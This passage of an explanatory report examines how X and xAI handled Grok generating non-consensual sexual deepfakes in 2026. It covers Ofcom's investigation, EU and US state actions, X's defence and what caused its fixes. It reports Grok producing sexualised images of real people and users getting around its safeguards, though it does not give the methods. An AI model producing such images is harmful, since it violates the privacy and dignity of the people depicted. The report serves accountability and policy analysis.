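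In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports. Instructions for getting around the restrictions were also circulating openly. The same month, Canada's privacy commissioner ruled that Grok's sexual deepfakes violated the country's privacy law. The company told him that it had halved their number, according to *Grok's sexualized deepfakes violate Canada's privacy law, watchdog rules* (2026), but he replied that many remained and that he was not satisfied.

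Sixteen days is a fair estimate of how long effective action took for X's public account, even though the block was imperfect. There is no comparable date for the app and website, because people kept finding images there after the company had announced its fixes.

### X's defence

X said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Pulso reports that X's safety team gave a fuller defence in November 2026, after two US states sued. The team argued that the people responsible had deliberately broken X's terms and evaded its safeguards, and that the company had strengthened those safeguards immediately. Automatic classifiers now check each request before Grok generates an image, then check the image itself. When people try to get around the classifiers, X acts against their accounts and reports them to the authorities.

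The company has also brought at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of creating such images, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

Users did request the images, and some of them broke the law. Suspending and prosecuting them may deter others. But in early January people hardly needed to evade anything, because they could ask Grok's public account for an edit and get it. The word "immediately" is also hard to reconcile with a first reduction after ten days. X's statement, as Pulso reports it, doesn't give the number of suspended accounts or reports to the police, so outsiders cannot judge how much enforcement took place.

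In its lawsuit, Virginia makes the stronger accusation that the weak safeguards were deliberate. It cites published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and the marketing of the "spicy mode". The company rejects the accusation, and no court has ruled on it.

### What outsiders could compel

The outside bodies had very different powers, and most of them needed months to use them.

| Outside body | What it can impose | Action by early December 2026 |
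|---|---|---|
| National governments | A block on access within the country | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok temporarily in January |
| Ofcom, the British regulator | Required changes and fines; through a court, loss of payment services, advertising or access to Britain | Investigation of X since 12 January, with no provisional findings by mid-October |
| European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Investigation of X since 26 January, with no decision |
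| EU and national authorities, under the AI Act | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Ban on AI systems that make such images since 2 December |
| Apple's and Google's app stores | Removal of an app | No known removal of Grok or X over the images |
| US states | Penalties and court orders, if they win | Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November |
| Private claimants | Compensation, if they win | Lawsuits pending |

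A block is the fastest measure a government can order, as the Turkish court did with some of Grok's content in July 2025. But a block protects only people inside the country, and it stops harmless uses along with harmful ones. App stores could act just as quickly and with much wider effect, but removing Grok's app would not have affected the account on X, which people can also reach through a web browser.

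The European Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks before it added Grok's features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle reported on 3 December that the case was still open. As of 5 December, X's only fine under the Digital Services Act was one of €120 million from a year earlier (Infokava, *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*).

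The AI Act's new ban targets the tool itself, so it can cover Grok's app as well as its posts on X. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* does not name Grok as a target of those questions.

Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer protection laws, which makes the company's promises part of the case. Virginia alleges that X misled people in January about what its changes would prevent, because users could still make the images in the app. The state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* reports that it also wants the companies to give up any profits from the practice.

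The British member of parliament Jess Asato alleges in a private suit that users made sexualised images of her with Grok. The company denies liability and argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated material cannot breach a person's privacy. It takes a narrower view of its legal duties than its public statements about such images might suggest.

Clubic reports that SpaceX, before selling shares to the public, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. Most of that risk comes from proceedings that take years, so it puts little pressure on a company to act within days.

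### Ofcom and the gap in its powers

Ofcom was one of the first regulators to act. It contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave the company until Friday to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. X answered on time, and Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to keep people from seeing it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. They must also update their risk assessments before making significant changes to a service.

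If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order changes and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a very serious breach continues, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. Ofcom has stressed that the legal bar for this is high and that it would not seek a block routinely.

Ofcom's powers depend on how an image reaches people. When Grok posts a picture on X, other users can see it, so the act's rules on illegal content apply. If someone makes the same picture in Grok's app, those rules generally do not apply unless the chatbot searched the internet to produce it or users can share it with one another there. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone service, only whether xAI was using proper age checks to keep children away from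 pornography. Reuters was still getting images from the standalone service that day.

Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information, and in February and March its researchers tested X and Grok with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that some pornography on X had remained visible to accounts without verified ages, which was unrelated to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case for the time being to concentrate on illegal content.

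Ofcom then moved on to deciding whether X had complied. If it has reasonable grounds to think X did not, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before any final decision. Nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice.

Ofcom made more progress with the standalone service, despite its weaker powers there. In October it announced that Grok's app and links no longer let people with British internet addresses view, generate or share pornographic content made with its image tools. The company had also stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom's only legal power over the standalone service concerned pornography, through the rules on age checks. The company went further than those rules require by blocking the material for British adults as well.

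Ofcom also says its contacts led to an earlier restriction in the standalone service on images of real people in revealing clothing, made around the time the investigation opened. This is hard to reconcile with what Conger and colleagues and Reuters found in the following weeks. The restriction may have applied only in certain countries or worked badly.

### Which pressure came first

X introduced the limit to paying users on 8 or 9 January, before Indonesia blocked Grok on the 10th and Malaysia did on the 11th. AsiaOne's account is therefore wrong to describe the limit as a response to those bans.

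Ofcom's deadline fits the timing of the limit better. The limit appeared three or four days after Ofcom first contacted X and no later than the day X's answer was due, so X could have cited it in that answer. But victims had been complaining for over a week, and *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) described criticism from governments around the world on 6 January. The company may also have favoured the limit because it could bring in subscriptions. X's reply to Ofcom might settle the question, but Ofcom refused a request to release it.

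The cause of the block on 14 January is even harder to isolate, because the two national bans, Ofcom's formal investigation and talk of banning X in Britain all came in the five days before it. Musk publicly dismissed the British pressure as a search for "any excuse for censorship", but the company may still have taken it into account.

The form of the corrections is better evidence of their cause than their order is. X restricted some functions only in places where the images were illegal, and the later changes to Grok's app applied only to people in Britain. These limits suggest that the law mattered, at least for those parts of the response, because a company responding mainly to public disgust or to its own zero-tolerance policy would have had little reason to limit the changes by location. The repair of X's age checks is even clearer evidence, because Ofcom identified a specific fault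 and X then fixed it.

The European Commission opened its investigation 12 days after the block, and the American states sued ten months after it. Both actions came too late to have caused the January corrections, though the prospect of such cases may have.

X's agreement with Ofcom on other content suggests that measurable targets help. In May, X promised to review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and to report figures quarterly. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* that this agreement was not part of the Grok case. X's first quarterly figures met the target, but Ofcom remained concerned about how much illegal content X actually removed. There is no such public target for how quickly X must stop its own chatbot.

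British and EU law also require a platform to assess the risks of a major change before making it, when problems are easiest to correct. X had good reason to expect questions about Grok. IT-Online reports that the Commission had asked X about the chatbot on 19 September 2025, including about July's antisemitic posts. Yet according to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok. The Commission has not yet decided whether X made the separate assessment that the act requires before such a launch.
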